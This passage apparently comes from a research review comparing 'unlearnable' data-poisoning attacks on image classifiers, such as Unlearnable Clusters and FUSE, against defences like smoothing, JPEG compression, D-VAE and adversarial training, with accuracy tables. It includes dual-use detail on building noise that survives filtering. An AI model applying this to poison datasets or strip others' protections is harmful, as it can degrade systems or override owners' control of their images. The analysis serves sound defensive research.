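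In that test, the trainer had no clean pictures of the poisoned breeds, whereas the trainers in the tests by Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had clean pictures of every class. The whole-class test is realistic for face recognition, where one person may control every picture of herself, but not for a cat owner, because a company can learn to recognise cats from other people's photographs.

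### Augmentation and smoothing

A trainer may defend against poison by altering the pictures during training. Mixup blends two pictures, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and Cutout blanks out a square. Gaussian smoothing averages each pixel with its neighbours, which blurs fine detail. *Unlearnable Clusters* tests these defences only against the two versions of its own poison, neither of which uses the pictures' labels. A ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures of the pets reached 62.31% accuracy.

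| Surrogate | No defence | Mixup | CutMix | Cutout | Gaussian smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 12.21% | 14.34% | 14.50% | 12.35% | 24.26% |
| CLIP | 4.69% | 11.96% | 6.21% | 12.29% | 18.59% |

Smoothing, one of the four defences, doubled accuracy with the ImageNet surrogate and quadrupled it with CLIP, but the trainer still recovered less than 40% of the clean accuracy. The paper describes the impact of all four defences as minimal, which is fair for Cutout with the ImageNet surrogate but understates the effect of smoothing.

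Augmentation has similarly modest effects on some label-guided noise. Cai and colleagues found that Mixup raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under synthetic noise from 13.54% to 26.99% on CIFAR-10. In Li and colleagues' tests with a pretrained network, Cutout made some poisons stronger, lowering accuracy under error-minimising noise from 61.82% to 51.60%.

Smoothing is a kind of low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Cai and colleagues argue that older poisons depend too much on these, so a trainer can filter them out. FUSE, which uses labels, is meant to put effective noise at every frequency. While making the noise, the attacker converts the noisy picture into frequencies, removes a random band and converts the rest back. The attacker then adjusts the noise so that the surrogate can still predict the label *y* from what is left:

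$$L_{\mathrm{RSM}}=L\big(f(\mathcal T(x+\delta)),\,y\big)-H(\delta)$$

𝒯 removes the random band, and *H*(δ) measures how evenly the noise is spread over the frequencies. *H* is 0 if all the noise is at one frequency and log 4, or about 1.39, if it is spread evenly over four. A second loss term uses the surrogate's prediction from the high frequencies as the target for its prediction from the low ones, so that both give the same false cue.

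| Attack | CIFAR-10, unfiltered | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-100, unfiltered | CIFAR-100, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 90.41% | 76.27% | 63.20% |
| Error-minimising | 16.42% | 23.56% | 3.95% | 28.64% |
| Synthetic | 13.54% | 54.16% | 9.00% | 28.25% |
| TUE | 10.03% | 52.16% | 1.21% | 58.64% |
| FUSE | 9.41% | 10.13% | 1.10% | 4.45% |

Filtering hardly affected FUSE, but accuracy on filtered CIFAR-10 rose to 57.35% when Cai and colleagues stopped removing random bands. The older attacks varied widely in how well they survived the filter. Error-minimising noise survived fairly well on CIFAR-10, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that this noise is mostly low-frequency.

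### Compression, purification and adversarial training

JPEG compression also removes fine detail, and a lower quality setting removes more. Li and colleagues found that BAIT held a pretrained model's accuracy to 20.41% at quality 30 and 27.48% at quality 20. At quality 10, accuracy reached 68.08%, close to the 73.95% from clean pictures at the same setting. The trainer could therefore defeat BAIT, but the model would be about 16 points less accurate than one trained on clean, uncompressed pictures.

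Cai and colleagues combined JPEG compression with low-pass filtering and trained a randomly initialized network. Accuracy under FUSE rose as JPEG quality fell, from 10.98% at quality 90 to 25.41% at quality 50 and 54.56% at quality 10. Accuracy at quality 50 was already two and a half times chance, although they describe the results as near random guessing over a wide range.

Purification methods are designed to remove the poison. Cai and colleagues tested three on CIFAR-10. D-VAE reconstructs each picture, AN-SDA tries to detect and suppress the poison, and orthogonal projection removes the parts of the data that a simple linear model uses to predict the class. The last column shows adversarial training, which changes the training instead of purifying the data.

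| Attack | D-VAE | AN-SDA | Orthogonal projection | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 92.76% | 90.16% | 84.99% |
| Error-minimising | 91.42% | 88.01% | 65.17% | 84.80% |
| Synthetic | 91.20% | 64.34% | 87.99% | 84.59% |
| Autoregressive | 91.77% | 80.20% | 13.03% | 83.17% |
| One-pixel | 88.95% | 78.83% | 87.94% | 11.08% |
| FUSE | 12.23% | 25.07% | 10.50% | 10.80% |

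All five attacks use labels. D-VAE recovered almost all the accuracy lost to the four older ones, so a trainer who suspects poisoning can often get a good model without knowing which attack the owner used. The gaps in the other columns show that an attack shouldn't count as robust just because it resists one defence.

FUSE resisted all four defences, but only its inventors have reported this. The result for adversarial training is the most surprising, because that method trains a model to ignore small changes like those that make up the noise. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues' poison left an adversarially trained model at 74.5%.

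### No direct comparison between the two families

None of these studies tests a standard label-guided attack and a label-free one under the same defence with the same kind of trainer. APBench used different kinds of trainer for the two types of attack. The Pets results can't provide this comparison either, because they come from a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice what Cai and colleagues allowed, and from larger images and a different filter.

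He and colleagues tested faint random noise as a defence against Contrastive Poisoning. The noise undid far more of the damage from the class-wise form, which uses labels, than from the sample-wise form, which doesn't. Labels may not be the cause, because the class-wise form also differs in repeating a pattern across pictures.

It is therefore unknown whether label-free noise is harder to remove than noise made with labels, or whether a trainer who can remove one kind can also remove the other. Researchers could find out by running Unlearnable Clusters twice on the pet images, once with the k-means groups and once with the true breeds, keeping the generator, surrogate and budget the same. They could then test both versions against smoothing, JPEG compression, D-VAE and adversarial training, with and without a pretrained network. They would also need a run with ten groups of whole breeds,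 because 37 patterns might be harder to remove than ten regardless of the labels.
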